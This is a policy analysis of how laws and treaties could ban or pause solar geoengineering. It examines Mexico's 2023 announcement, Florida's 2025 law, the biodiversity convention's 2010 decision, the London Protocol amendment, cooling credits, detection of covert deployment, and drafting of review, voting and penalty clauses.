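Research on solar geoengineering shares most of its methods with ordinary atmospheric science. In 2020 the US Congress, partly with solar geoengineering in mind, began funding a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) programme on the Earth's radiation budget, the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat. Scientists in the programme have used aircraft and balloons to measure the particles already in the stratosphere. Climate modellers need those measurements even if nobody ever injects particles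 there, and so does anyone planning an injection programme.

Research flights through volcanic plumes raise the same difficulty. The crew releases nothing, but measures how quickly sulphur dioxide turns into particles and how large the particles grow. These measurements help scientists predict how much an eruption will cool the planet, and would also help an engineer work out how much sulphur a deployment needs.

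A ban on all work relevant to solar geoengineering would stop both. A ban on work that scientists describe as solar geoengineering would let a team escape by leaving the term out of its grant application, and would penalise NOAA for being open about its aims. It would be better to define development by what the work produces. The law could cover designing, making or testing:

- a material chosen to reflect sunlight after release into the atmosphere
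- equipment for releasing such a material
- an operating plan for deployment, such as a schedule of injection sites and amounts.

The drafter would then exempt measurements of particles or clouds that the researchers did not create, and calculations of how deployment would affect the climate, ecosystems or people. NOAA's measurements and the plume flights would be legal whatever the researchers' motives.

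Modelling is still hard to handle in a ban, because every simulation of injection needs a schedule. A team that compares twenty schedules to find the one that disturbs the monsoon least has produced an operating plan. Exempting all modelling is probably safer, since a schedule can't cool anything without aircraft and material. Campaigners might reply that a well-tuned schedule makes deployment look safer than it is. A drafter who agrees could limit the exemption to simulations that use already published schedules.

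Supporters of a ban think such distinctions are manageable. VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues point out in *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering* that limits on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons research do not hinder other work in those fields. The comparison is encouraging, but the weapons treaties are much more precise than the non-use letter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A solar geoengineering treaty could borrow this test. A few grams of reflective powder in a laboratory would plausibly qualify as chemistry research, but a hundred tonnes held by a company with a high-altitude aircraft probably would not.

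### Money, permits and patents

Ending public grants is the easiest measure, and unlike a ban on releases, it reaches indoor work. Under the non-use letter, agencies would have to stop supporting development "domestically and through international institutions", which arguably doesn't cover a grant paid directly to a foreign university. The word "anywhere" would close that gap.

A ban on outdoor experiments takes more work because the state needs a law that binds private people, an authority that can investigate, and a penalty. But the ban then applies equally to a university, a foundation's grantee and a start-up. A permit system could have the same effect if the authority had orders to refuse every application, but a later government could reverse those orders without changing the law.

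Refusing patents mostly affects companies, and trade law complicates it. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a member may refuse to patent an invention if it needs to prevent commercial use to avoid serious harm to the environment, but not merely because its own law prohibits that use. A government that refused patents but left commercial deployment legal would therefore have a weak case. The non-use letter comes close to doing this, since its commitment on deployment, read literally, does not cover a company that uses its own technology. A drafter should pair the patent clause with a ban on commercial use and a formal finding of environmental risk. Refusing patents would also give governments less early information about what companies are doing, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months.

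These three measures still leave privately funded indoor work legal. A law could prohibit development regardless of who funds it, but officials would then have to inspect private laboratories and computers, and universities would object on grounds of academic freedom. Requiring private developers to register their projects and name their funders would be less intrusive. The government would then know about a company such as Stardust before it was ready to begin flights.

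### Five cases under the non-use agreement

The table applies the letter's clauses on public money, outdoor experiments and patents to five projects.

| Project | Public money | Outdoor ban | Patents | Where the wording leaves doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model run | Allowed if it studies effects | Does not apply | Do not apply | Whether a search for the best injection sites is development |
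| A laboratory study of particles | Allowed for general chemistry, forbidden for choosing a material | Does not apply | Refused for a particle meant for solar geoengineering | Most such studies do both |
| A flight through a volcanic plume | Allowed | Does not apply | Do not apply | Whether testing an instrument meant for injection plumes is development |
| A one-tonne release | Forbidden | Forbidden | Refused for the equipment | Releases on the high seas, or for a different stated purpose |
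| A company's aircraft design | Forbidden if the state pays, otherwise no clause applies | Does not apply to design | Refused | Test flights with empty tanks, and aircraft with other uses |

Laboratory studies are the hardest case, because testing a candidate material such as calcium carbonate also adds to basic knowledge. Under the product-based definition, a reviewer would ask whether the project was choosing a material, and could often tell from the list of samples. A study that ranked ten candidate powders by reflectivity would look like development, unlike a study of one powder's chemistry.

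The one-tonne release looks like the clearest case, but a lawyer could still dispute it. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement letter describes its target as technologies "at planetary scale". That limit does not appear in the commitment on outdoor experiments. If the tonne were sea salt sprayed to shade a coral reef, the researchers would argue that the planetary limit covers the whole agreement. Their opponents would reply that the letter's possible exception for local methods mentions only changes to the reflectivity of surfaces, and so seems to leave clouds inside the ban. The drafter should settle in the text whether such trials are banned, since they are among the few outdoor projects with local public support.

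With investors' money, a company could design a whole fleet of aircraft, build a prototype and perhaps fly it, as long as it released nothing. Refusing patents might not stop the company either, because an aircraft that carries 15 tonnes to 20 kilometres could also carry cameras or communications equipment, and a patent application could describe those uses instead.

### Mexico's announcement

Several authors describe Mexico as the first country to ban solar geoengineering. In 2022 Make Sunsets launched two balloons of sulphur dioxide from Baja California Sur without asking the government or people nearby. According to Climate Home News' *Mexico plans to ban solar geoengineering after rogue experiment* (2023), it was soon selling "cooling credits" for later flights at $10 each, claiming that one gram in the stratosphere offsets a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. *No Governance Is Governance*,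 by Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, calls this formula misleading because carbon dioxide far outlasts the sulphur and because scientists had meant the ratio for planetary programmes lasting decades.

The environment ministry and the national science council responded on 13 January 2023 with a joint press release, Semarnat's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023). The headline covers experiments in general. In the text, the ministry promises "a strategy to prohibit these practices" and undertakes to stop "any large-scale practice". The Spanish original, Conacyt's *Comunicado 344* (2023), contains the same phrase, so the limit to large-scale work is not a translation error. A few grams or even kilograms of sulphur dioxide are not large-scale, so the promise does not clearly cover the launches that prompted it.

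That May, an official described a much broader ban. In C2G's *An interview with Agustín Ávila* (2023), the interviewer asked Ávila, the ministry's director of climate policy, whether the prohibition also covered research, indoors or outdoors, and he answered, "All." He expected a decree soon, but he also said later in the interview that the subject needed more scientific studies. In his written notes, *Geoingenieria Climatica*, he accepted that treaties such as the one protecting the ozone layer apply only indirectly, and that Mexico would need a national agreement on stratospheric aerosols.

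No decree seems to have followed. In March 2023 the ministry had not set a date, according to The Jakarta Post's *Mexico to ban controversial solar geoengineering* (2023), and in 2025 Carabajal and colleagues still described an "intention to ban". VanDeveer and colleagues therefore overstate what happened when they say that the launches led to an immediate national ban.

On 26 August 2026 President Claudia Sheinbaum sent Congress a bill for a new general environmental law, with tougher penalties and a new kind of assessment for very large projects. Crónica's *Cambio climático ¿una materia relegada?* (2026) describes the bill without mentioning solar geoengineering. Unless the bill has a clause on it, Mexico's ban still rests on a press release. The authorities might be able to stop another launch under general environmental or aviation rules, but they probably could not prosecute someone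 for modelling solar geoengineering.

The announcement has still had some effect, since Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada. Its effect on science is harder to judge. According to *Presiones y frenos a la geoingeniería*, a critical column in Sur, the Degrees Initiative, which supports research in developing countries, sent representatives to Mexico to promote studies of how solar geoengineering would affect Mexico and Central America. The press release would allow these studies but Ávila's answer would not, and there is no decree that a Mexican scientist deciding whether to apply could consult.

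### The American state laws

Some American states have passed bans, though mostly not for the non-use campaign's reasons. Tennessee's 2024 law bars the intentional release of substances into the air for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. It has no penalty clause, so the general penalties in the state's air pollution law seem to apply. Florida became the second state with a ban in 2025, according to WPTV's *New law bans cloud seeding, weather modification in Florida*, and Louisiana passed a similar one the same year.

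Florida's law is the most detailed. *Chapter 2025-157* (Florida Legislature, 2025) bans releasing a chemical, substance or apparatus into the state's air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". It sets no minimum amount and makes no exception for research. Each release is a separate felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Pilots face the same prison term but a maximum fine of $5,000. The law also applies to a company's officers, directors and employees.

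Before 2025 an operator could get a licence for weather modification in Florida, and working without one was a misdemeanour. Legislators repealed the whole licensing system. They also removed a provision that let the state run its own weather modification research and experiments, so the law ends a form of public research as well as banning releases.

The purpose test exempts commercial flights, because airlines do not release sulphur to cool the planet. This answers David Keith's objection to Mexico's plan. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jakarta Post, that a ban could not be enforced because every commercial flight puts sulphur in the stratosphere.

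The same wording covers more than solar geoengineering. It clearly bans cloud seeding, the release of particles to make rain. According to EHN's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*, the bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, also had rock weathering in mind. That method removes carbon dioxide by spreading crushed rock, usually on land, so the law probably doesn't cover it. Read literally, the law does cover an orange grower who makes fog to protect trees from frost and a café that cools its terrace with a fine mist. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge either, but a careful drafter would not rely on their discretion. Setting a minimum quantity, or banning only releases that have effects beyond the operator's own land, would solve the problem.

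The law does not restrict indoor research. A company could design aircraft and test particles indoors in Miami, and a university could model deployment with state money. The law covers more kinds of activity than the non-use agreement but prohibits far fewer stages of their development.

Enforcement has fallen mainly on airports. Since October 2025 they have had to report each month any aircraft with equipment that could be used for a banned release, and an airport that does not comply loses state funding. Wilder (2025), in *Florida Bans Wx Modification Aircraft at Public Airports*, reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier wrote to all 125 public-use airports in July 2025. He said the duty covers aircraft with any part that can emit chemicals into the atmosphere, which would include every aircraft with a fuel-burning engine. Palm Beach and Daytona Beach airports now require prior permission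 for aircraft with geoengineering equipment.

No one seems to have been prosecuted in the first months of Florida's law, and there may have been no violations to find. Operators must report weather modification to NOAA, and none had ever reported any in Florida, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which Wilder cites. The state also invites the public to report violations by telephone, email or an online form. Because many people believe that ordinary aircraft trails are secret spraying, officials could spend most of their time on those reports. A scientist could legally fly a measuring instrument over Florida but might have trouble finding an airport to use.

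### How such a ban fails, and what supporters answer

Work banned in one country can move to another. The company Make Sunsets has moved both into and out of Mexico, and Frank Biermann suspects that it first chose Mexico because it feared legal or public trouble in the United States. A national ban protects a country's own territory from experiments but does little elsewhere. Supporters therefore want other countries to adopt the ban, and VanDeveer and colleagues propose three ways to do this without waiting for a UN treaty.

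In one design, civil society leads. Research funders, national academies and campaign groups restrict the technology within their own spheres, and governments follow. The model is the campaign against landmines, which six organisations founded and which led to a treaty. The United States never joined, but pressure from the campaign made its landmine policy stricter, which is good evidence that a norm can influence a state that rejects the treaty. That influence may not last, however. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, and a government that feared a heatwave might likewise leave a non-use treaty.

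A ban could also be written into regional treaties, perhaps in Africa, Latin America or Europe. Twelve African states negotiated the Bamako Convention, which bans imports of hazardous waste, because they thought the global treaty on such waste did too little to protect them. It now has 27 parties. A similar treaty could work well against experiments, because a state can refuse a foreign research team much as it can refuse a shipment of waste. It would offer little protection against deployment, since particles injected over another continent would spread above the region.

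In the remaining design, a few like-minded states form a club and invite others. Five countries signed the Schengen Agreement on open borders, and the area now has more than 25 members. Eighteen countries began the talks that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now covers most of the world. But Schengen countries got easier travel, and states that gave up nuclear weapons got a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. At least as VanDeveer and colleagues describe it, a non-use club would give its members no benefits that outsiders wouldn't also get. It would probably grow faster if members shared satellite monitoring or climate data only with each other.

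Florida's law is open to the relabelling that Parson and Keith warned about. A scientist who released a kilogram of sulphate to watch the particles grow could say she meant to study sunlight, not affect it, and a court might agree. The law would then cover a company that advertises cooling but not the university experiment that the non-use campaign wants to stop. The campaign's supporters can point to weapons treaties, under which quantities and equipment count as well as stated aims. Researchers who relabel their work also cannot present their results as progress in solar geoengineering or raise money for it under that name, and preventing that kind of normalisation is much of what the campaign wants.

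If a state cuts only public funding, some of the work will continue with private money. VanDeveer and colleagues want to enlist private research funders in the movement. A philanthropic foundation might join because it has a reputation to protect. Venture capitalists who have already paid for the work are less likely to join, so a ban meant to stop them needs to name private development explicitly.

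Vague wording can also stop research that nobody meant to stop. The Legal Planet author who signed the non-use letter concedes that its funding clause is easy to mistake for a wider ban on research, and says he will keep urging the organisers to clarify which research they support. VanDeveer and colleagues add to the confusion by calling for campaigners to work with funding agencies to "further curtail research and development", whereas the letter promises to restrict only development. A cautious grants officer would notice the difference and reject borderline applications.

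Having no rules can also discourage research. Carabajal and colleagues conclude that the lack of regulation in Latin America fosters mistrust and restricts research that could be valuable and responsible. A precise ban might therefore suit a modeller in Mexico City better than the present uncertainty. The treaty could let scientists ask the authority for a binding ruling before they apply for funding, and require the authority to answer within a fixed time and publish its reasons.

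A country that has stopped research may also be unable to judge what others do. Supporters answer that the letter protects atmospheric and climate research, which would be enough to read satellite data, estimate a dose of sulphur and calculate its effect on rainfall. But a government would also want to know how soon a rival could be ready and how much its aircraft could carry. Engineers learn that mostly by doing the kind of work the agreement would end.

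The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members keep small amounts of toxic agents for research on protection. A non-use treaty could likewise exempt work on detecting and assessing other states' programmes. Such exemptions are easy to abuse. The Biological Weapons Convention also permits protective work but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. An exemption for solar geoengineering should therefore require scientists to publish their methods and results and to let other members visit their laboratories.

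## Writing a moratorium on deployment only

A moratorium that bars only deployment spares officials from telling engineering apart from atmospheric chemistry or inspecting laboratories. But the technology can keep improving while the moratorium runs, so each year more people could break it and more of them have a reason to want it lifted. The text has to specify whom the moratorium binds, what it bars, which research it exempts, how long it lasts and the conditions for lifting it. It also needs a body that decides, a way of finding breaches and a penalty for them. Governments have attempted this twice. The biodiversity convention's 2010 decision covers solar geoengineering but has almost no legal force. The London Protocol's 2013 amendment is well drafted but concerns the ocean.

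### The biodiversity decision of 2010

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty of 1992, has 196 parties. Meeting in Japan in 2010, they adopted decision X/33, whose paragraph 8(w) is the nearest thing the world has to a moratorium on solar geoengineering. The secretariat prints it in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. Under this one long sentence, governments should ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place:

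- "in the absence of science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms"
- until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks
- except for "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting".

Exempt studies must also be justified by a need for specific data and undergo a thorough environmental assessment beforehand. They must comply with the convention's Article 3, which makes states responsible for environmental damage that activities under their control cause beyond their borders.

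A footnote defines geoengineering, until a more precise definition is agreed, as any technology that deliberately reduces incoming sunlight or increases carbon uptake on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. Read literally, this definition could include a very large tree plantation. A drafter concerned only with solar geoengineering should leave out the part about carbon.

The research exemption is unclear about outdoor releases, the subject people disagree about most. A laboratory is a controlled setting, but a patch of stratosphere is hard to describe as one, because the wind carries the particles away. If it isn't one, the decision already bars all outdoor releases. Researchers can reply that nobody would demand a thorough environmental assessment of a laboratory study, so the parties must have had some field work in mind. The text supports either view, so a new moratorium should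 state whether it allows outdoor releases and, if so, up to what yearly total.

A worse fault of the lifting condition is that nobody is responsible for applying it, so any government could announce that the scientific basis had become adequate and go ahead. It is also unclear how the sentence's two tests combine. If states set up a global regulator, the "absence" of one would end, and a lawyer could argue that the moratorium had ended too, even if the scientific basis were still inadequate.

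All of this is only advice. Paragraph 8 invites governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider the guidance that follows, even where that guidance uses the word "ensure". As Climate Home News notes, the decision is not legally binding and the United States is not a party to the treaty. That absence is serious because Horton et al. think that only the United States and China could deploy against strong opposition.

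In 2012 the parties asked one another to report what they had done about paragraph 8(w) of the decision, and the secretariat requested these reports in 2013 and 2015. A later decision records that "very few Parties responded", according to InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, a page on the UN's portal for environmental treaties. The parties also noted in 2012 that they had no common understanding of where a global control mechanism should be placed.

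The parties returned to the subject at their sixteenth meeting, in Colombia in 2024, at the urging of Pacific island states. Fernández Pradel (2024) recounts in *COP16* that in the final session they deleted a paragraph on the harm geoengineering could do to biodiversity and to the livelihoods of Indigenous peoples and local communities, but reaffirmed the earlier decisions. The new text, as quoted by ETC Group (2024), "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation". "Urges" is stronger than "invites", but it is still not binding. The parties also asked again for reports on national measures.

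Campaigners call the result a de facto moratorium. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* describes it more mildly, as a precautionary approach that urges countries to be careful. Each description is partly right, because the sentence is worded like a moratorium but has the legal weight of a recommendation.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the seventeenth meeting closed in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026 with all the major texts agreed. The parties do not seem to have lifted the moratorium there. A week later the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition opposed to geoengineering, called on governments to uphold the "long-standing and repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium at the climate talks in Antalya, and its appeal cited no new decision from Yerevan. It is still worth checking paragraph 8(w) against the Yerevan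 decision on biodiversity and climate change before quoting it in a legal text. The parties next meet in Quito in 2028.

### The London Protocol amendment of 2013

The London Protocol is a 1996 treaty against dumping waste at sea. In 2008, when companies were planning to fertilise the ocean with iron and sell carbon credits for the plankton that grew, its members agreed a non-binding resolution against any ocean fertilisation except legitimate research. In October 2013 they adopted an amendment that would make this rule legally binding.

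The amendment adds an article that bars members from allowing anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed kind of marine geoengineering, unless the list permits it under licence. The list, in an annex, has only one entry so far, ocean fertilisation, which it permits only for legitimate scientific research. A second annex explains how officials should judge whether a project qualifies. The project must add to scientific knowledge, go through peer review and commit to publishing its results. Nobody may make a direct financial gain from the experiment, and commercial interests may not influence its design. Officials must also assess environmental effects and consult countries that the work might affect.

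This is much better drafted than the biodiversity decision, particularly in how it defines the activity. Ocean fertilisation means anything people do with the principal intention of making plankton grow, except ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs. Their reason for growing plankton is irrelevant, so the definition would still have covered the 2012 iron project off British Columbia, whose organisers said they wanted to restore salmon. A moratorium on solar geoengineering could similarly cover any release "with the intention of increasing the reflection of sunlight", whether the operator wanted to cool the planet, shade a reef, sell credits or publish a paper. It would not cover airlines, because their emissions are not intended to reflect sunlight.

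The list is also useful because members can add an activity without rewriting the treaty. In 2022 they chose four more techniques to evaluate, two of which would reflect sunlight: marine cloud brightening and spreading reflective material on the sea. The next year they stated that work on the four, other than legitimate research, should be deferred. But it is doubtful whether spraying seawater into the air counts as placing matter in the sea, and stratospheric injection from an inland airfield certainly does not.

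The amendment's weakness is that too few states have accepted it. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the protocol's members, more than 35 states, and by 2023 it had six: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Even if several more have joined since, it is almost certainly not in force today, thirteen years after its adoption. The United States has never ratified the protocol itself. Perhaps governments saw little urgency once commercial fertilisation had faded and the 2008 resolution existed. The drafter of a solar geoengineering moratorium could avoid this delay by setting a low fixed number of ratifications, say twenty, and by letting states apply the treaty provisionally from the day they sign.

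The next table sets the two precedents beside wording that would repair their gaps.

| Clause | Biodiversity decision, 2010 | London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Better wording for solar geoengineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | States that accept it, for their ships, aircraft and ports | States, for their territory, companies, citizens, ships and aircraft |
| What it bars | Large-scale geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Fertilising the sea to grow plankton | Releases meant to reflect sunlight, above a yearly total; preparations for them; sale of credits |
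| Exempt research | Small studies in a controlled setting | Assessed research without direct profit | Indoor research, and outdoor releases below the total under permit |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | No end date |
| Lifting condition | An adequate scientific basis | None | A published assessment, then a vote on one named programme |
| Who decides | Unstated | Two-thirds of members voting | A majority of richer and of poorer states |
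| Monitoring | Voluntary reports | Reports on permits | Shared satellite data, aircraft tracking and notice of research flights |
| Penalties | None | Each state's own law | National criminal law, plus agreed trade measures |

### A company that prepares while use is barred

Stardust, which has $75 million from investors to develop particles and spraying equipment, could carry on almost unchanged under a deployment-only moratorium, because a rule against use would not stop it from designing aircraft, testing particles indoors or stockpiling them. In May 2026 the weekly newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) listed an SRM360 article headed "Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling", so the company has made some progress on materials.

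Janos Pasztor, who worked for the company as a consultant, told Climate Home News that it was also developing its own code of conduct for launching particles into the stratosphere. He took this as a reason for governments to act, since otherwise the industry would be left to judge its own conduct. General company law gives only limited protection. An article by Luis Armando Martínez, which the newsletter summarises, argues that the corporate law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, may become an important constraint on private stratospheric injection in the United States, because directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. He finds that the same law could also encourage opportunism.

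The moratorium would change the company's interests more than its activities. Its investors can expect little return until a government buys the system, and no member government can buy it for use while the moratorium lasts. At every review, the company would therefore have a strong motive to argue for lifting the moratorium, and it would probably hold the best data on its own particles. Pasztor's point applies here too, because officials who had to rely on those data would be letting the seller assess its own product.

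A drafter can deal with this by barring preparations as well as use, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when it forbids members to make military preparations to use chemical weapons. For solar geoengineering, a prototype aircraft and a few hundred kilograms of particles would count as research. Ordering a fleet, signing a contract that promised deployment, or stockpiling more purpose-made particles than the yearly limit on releases would count as preparation. Stocks are a useful sign only for special materials. Sulphur dioxide is a common industrial chemical, so for sulphur the clause has to focus on aircraft.

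Supporters of research may object that the clause would leave the world unready. Governments that decided to deploy would first have to order the aircraft, which could take years. But the same delay protects everybody else, because a state that wanted to break the moratorium would have to spend those years preparing where others could see it. A drafter who thinks readiness matters more could allow governments, but not companies, to build a small fleet under joint inspection. That would weaken the moratorium, and the drafter should say so in the text instead of leaving "preparation" undefined.

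Whichever way that choice goes, developers should also have to publish their safety results and the composition of their particles, and nobody with a financial stake in the technology should sit on a review panel.

### Cooling credits

A limit on the size of releases would not stop the sale of cooling credits, which Make Sunsets has priced at $10 per gram of sulphur dioxide. A company that released one tonne, the most that the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology would call small, could sell a million credits for $10 million. Parson and Keith's moratorium threshold of 0.01 watts per square metre corresponds to about 100,000 tonnes a year, or 100 billion credits. If each gram offset a tonne of carbon dioxide, as the seller claims, those credits would offset more than twice the world's annual emissions, so the company would run out of customers long before it reached the limit.

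Credits do damage when buyers use them to offset emissions. Someone who burns enough coal to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and buys one credit has cancelled the warming for a year at best, but the carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for centuries. A government that counted such credits towards its emissions target would be reporting a cut it had not made. For that reason, the European Commission's scientific advisers want a ban on using them to meet international climate obligations. HOME Alliance similarly wants governments to exclude credits for marine carbon removal from the Paris Agreement's carbon markets and from national targets.

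The advisers' version stops states from using the credits but leaves a company free to sell them to people who want to offset their flights. A complete clause would bar members from accepting any credit for reflected sunlight and bar anyone in their territory from selling one. The London Protocol amendment suggests a further safeguard, which is to deny the research exemption to any project that earns money directly from its releases. Otherwise a seller could publish some measurements and call its balloons an experiment. A university could still take grants or charge for its data afterwards, provided the drafter defines "directly".

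### Whether anyone could deploy in secret

States will hesitate to give up deployment if a rival could carry it out unnoticed. In a 2026 paper, Wake Smith and four colleagues examined whether outsiders could detect a covert programme of stratospheric injection. According to Solar Geoengineering Updates, they conclude that a small experiment with negligible effects could stay hidden, but that other states would detect any programme large enough to affect their climate well before it did so. They say civilians can already detect such a programme reliably by using satellites to look for plumes of the gases that form sulphate, or by watching for the fleet of high-flying aircraft it would need.

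A rough calculation supports them. At the Royal Society's figure of 15 tonnes a flight, a programme at Parson and Keith's threshold would need about 18 flights a day all year, using aircraft that can carry heavy loads well above the height of normal airliners. Military pilots can switch off the transponders that let the public follow their flights, but a government cannot easily hide the airfields, tankers and crews. A programme of 1,000 tonnes a year would take about 67 flights, little more than one a week, and a state could pass those off as ordinary research.

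Smith's finding is a strong argument for a moratorium that applies only above a substantial threshold. Members can verify a rule against large-scale deployment without entering one another's laboratories, while a ban on one-tonne experiments would depend largely on trust. The finding also implies that inspectors should look for the aircraft and the gas, because detecting a programme's effect on temperature could take centuries.

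The satellite method detects the gases from which sulphate forms, so it would miss a programme that lifted solid particles. Monitors would then lose one of their two reliable methods and have to depend mainly on spotting the fleet. A monitoring clause should therefore also fund instruments that measure particles directly and oblige members to keep them running, since a government that preferred not to detect a programme could let its satellites age. Because finding a plume does not identify who made it, members should also agree in advance to share flight records when someone reports one.

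### Lifting conditions and review dates

The European Commission's scientific advisers see their review every five to ten years as a safeguard, since a policy based on uncertain science should change if the science does. But Linda Schneider of the Heinrich Böll Foundation warned in EnviroNews Nigeria of an "open-ended negotiation process" that could end in deployment. Coraina de la Plaza, who coordinates the HOME Alliance, said the possible effects of solar geoengineering were too vast and unpredictable for the EU even to consider reviewing its position.

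Past moratoria support the critics less than they might expect. In 1983 the members of the older London dumping convention suspended the dumping of radioactive waste while scientists reviewed its effects. They extended the suspension indefinitely in 1985 and turned it into a ban in 1993, with a new scientific study due every 25 years. The International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium required a full assessment by 1990. It is still in force, mainly because changing it takes three-quarters of the votes.

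The whaling case also shows that a moratorium nobody can lift may survive in name while the members who most want to act find ways around it. Norway lodged an objection, as the treaty allows, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan kept killing whales under an exemption for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

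Neither case involved an emerging industry, so the critics have fair reason to worry more about this one. The pressure is already growing. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, the non-profit that organised it, said the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which the existing approach could still deliver a safe climate. People who believe that will bring urgent arguments to a review.

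The critics have most to fear from a review that reopens the whole question by default. Some moratoriums lapse on a set date unless members vote to renew them, which hands the advantage to whoever wants them gone, since a blocked vote is enough. The critics' worry therefore calls for a rule that the moratorium continues whatever happens at the review. The advisers worry that governments might cling to a restriction after the evidence had changed, and to answer them the text must make the review unavoidable and its results public. Wording along these lines would do both:

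1. The prohibition remains in force until the parties replace it under paragraph 4. A review, or the failure to complete one, does not suspend it.
2. Every ten years an independent panel shall publish an assessment of the evidence. The panel shall consider whether to tighten the prohibition or make it permanent, as well as whether to relax it.
3. Each party shall reply in writing to the panel's findings within one year.
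4. The parties may authorise a specific programme, with a maximum yearly release and a plan for ending it gradually. The prohibition continues to apply to all other deployment.

Reviewing the evidence every ten years is better than every five because it accumulates slowly. Experiments small enough to be legal cannot reveal much about regional rainfall, so a panel that met every five years would mostly be comparing new versions of the same models. An eruption on the scale of Pinatubo would be far more informative, so the clause could require an extra assessment three years after one. It could also require one if somebody discovered an undeclared programme.

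Paragraph 4 provides for authorising one programme at a time, which avoids a problem that neither precedent addresses. When an ordinary moratorium ends, the law goes back to what it was before, which for solar geoengineering is almost no law at all. A single vote to lift the moratorium would therefore free every state and company to deploy, including those whose plans nobody had examined.

It is harder to decide what the parties must find before they authorise anything. The EU's ethics group would require solid proof of safety, among other things, but nobody could prove that regional rainfall was safe from disruption without a test that amounted to deployment. A moratorium with that condition is in effect a ban, and a government that wants a ban should say so. Biller-Andorno and colleagues themselves describe large-scale experiments, particularly in the stratosphere, as a slippery slope to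 deployment, so they can hardly have meant such tests to supply the proof.

A condition that could in principle be met would depend on things people can observe. The panel might have to find that independent models agree on the direction of rainfall changes in the regions most at risk, and that measured particle growth falls within the range the models assume. The parties might have to show that their emissions were falling on a stated path, so that the programme had a foreseeable end, and that a fund existed to compensate countries for harm. The emissions condition would give anyone who wanted deployment a reason to support cuts. The non-use campaign would presumably reject these conditions as too weak because they require less than proof. People who would accept nothing less than proof should prefer a ban.

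### Who decides, and who can refuse

No existing body is an obvious choice to hold the vote. The United States is not a party to the biodiversity convention or the London Protocol, and the protocol deals only with the sea. In the Security Council, any one of five countries could block a decision that affected everyone.

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are a more promising place for a moratorium. Every state has joined them, they have a standing panel of scientists, and the leading method, putting sulphate in the stratosphere, falls within their subject because it damages ozone. When members of the Montreal Protocol vote to tighten controls on a chemical, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the others. The same rule for solar geoengineering would prevent rich countries from authorising a programme against the wishes of most poor ones,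 or the reverse. But the ozone treaties do not cover monsoons or war, and their members might not want to risk a successful system by taking on such a bitter dispute.

The 2026 negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London, which ended without agreement, suggests how difficult it would be to reach a vote. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the delegations walked out in the first round, which was set in the present. News of climate disasters in the later rounds hardly changed anyone's position. The organisers also invented a campaign group funded by the fuel industry. The group pretended to support independent research while it obstructed cooperation and weakened the scientists' position.

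The players may have been more stubborn than real diplomats, who have other business with each other to protect. A treaty could still easily address some of what went wrong. Requiring members to announce every research flight in advance and let other members send an observer would have given the delegations a way to check their suspicions of secret programmes. Smith's paper offers similar reassurance, since a rival might hide research flights but could hardly hide deployment. Organisations that attend the talks should have to disclose who pays them. And if disasters do not bring the parties together, governments should not plan to negotiate the procedure for lifting the moratorium during one.

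A deployment-only moratorium also lets the United States and China keep their research, which their players in the exercise refused to give up. The exercise did not really test this advantage. The two governments could begin with a modest mutual promise not to deploy without notice, and agree on monitoring later.

### Penalties

Companies and individuals are the easier case. Like the London Protocol, the treaty could require each member to punish breaches under its own law, wherever its companies, ships or aircraft operate, which would close the gap over the high seas. A fine should exceed what the operator could earn from the release, and officials should be able to ground the aircraft at once.

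States are harder to punish. If the ten states that could build the fleet for a large programme agreed not to export suitable aircraft to anyone who broke the moratorium, most other countries could not deploy on a scale that mattered. Export controls would not restrain those ten, however. Against the United States or China, other countries would have only the ordinary tools of diplomacy and trade, and nobody would believe a threat of anything stronger.

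The penalty clause must also cover a breach that nobody stopped in time. An order to halt is harmless in the first year, but after twenty years at full scale it would cause termination shock. If a programme has run long enough to hide significant warming, the treaty should require the state to hand control to an international body, which would phase out the releases over decades. This rule gives a determined state an incentive to keep going until the other members no longer dare to stop it, so they need to act in the first year or two, when the aircraft are already visible.

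## Deciding which experiments may go ahead

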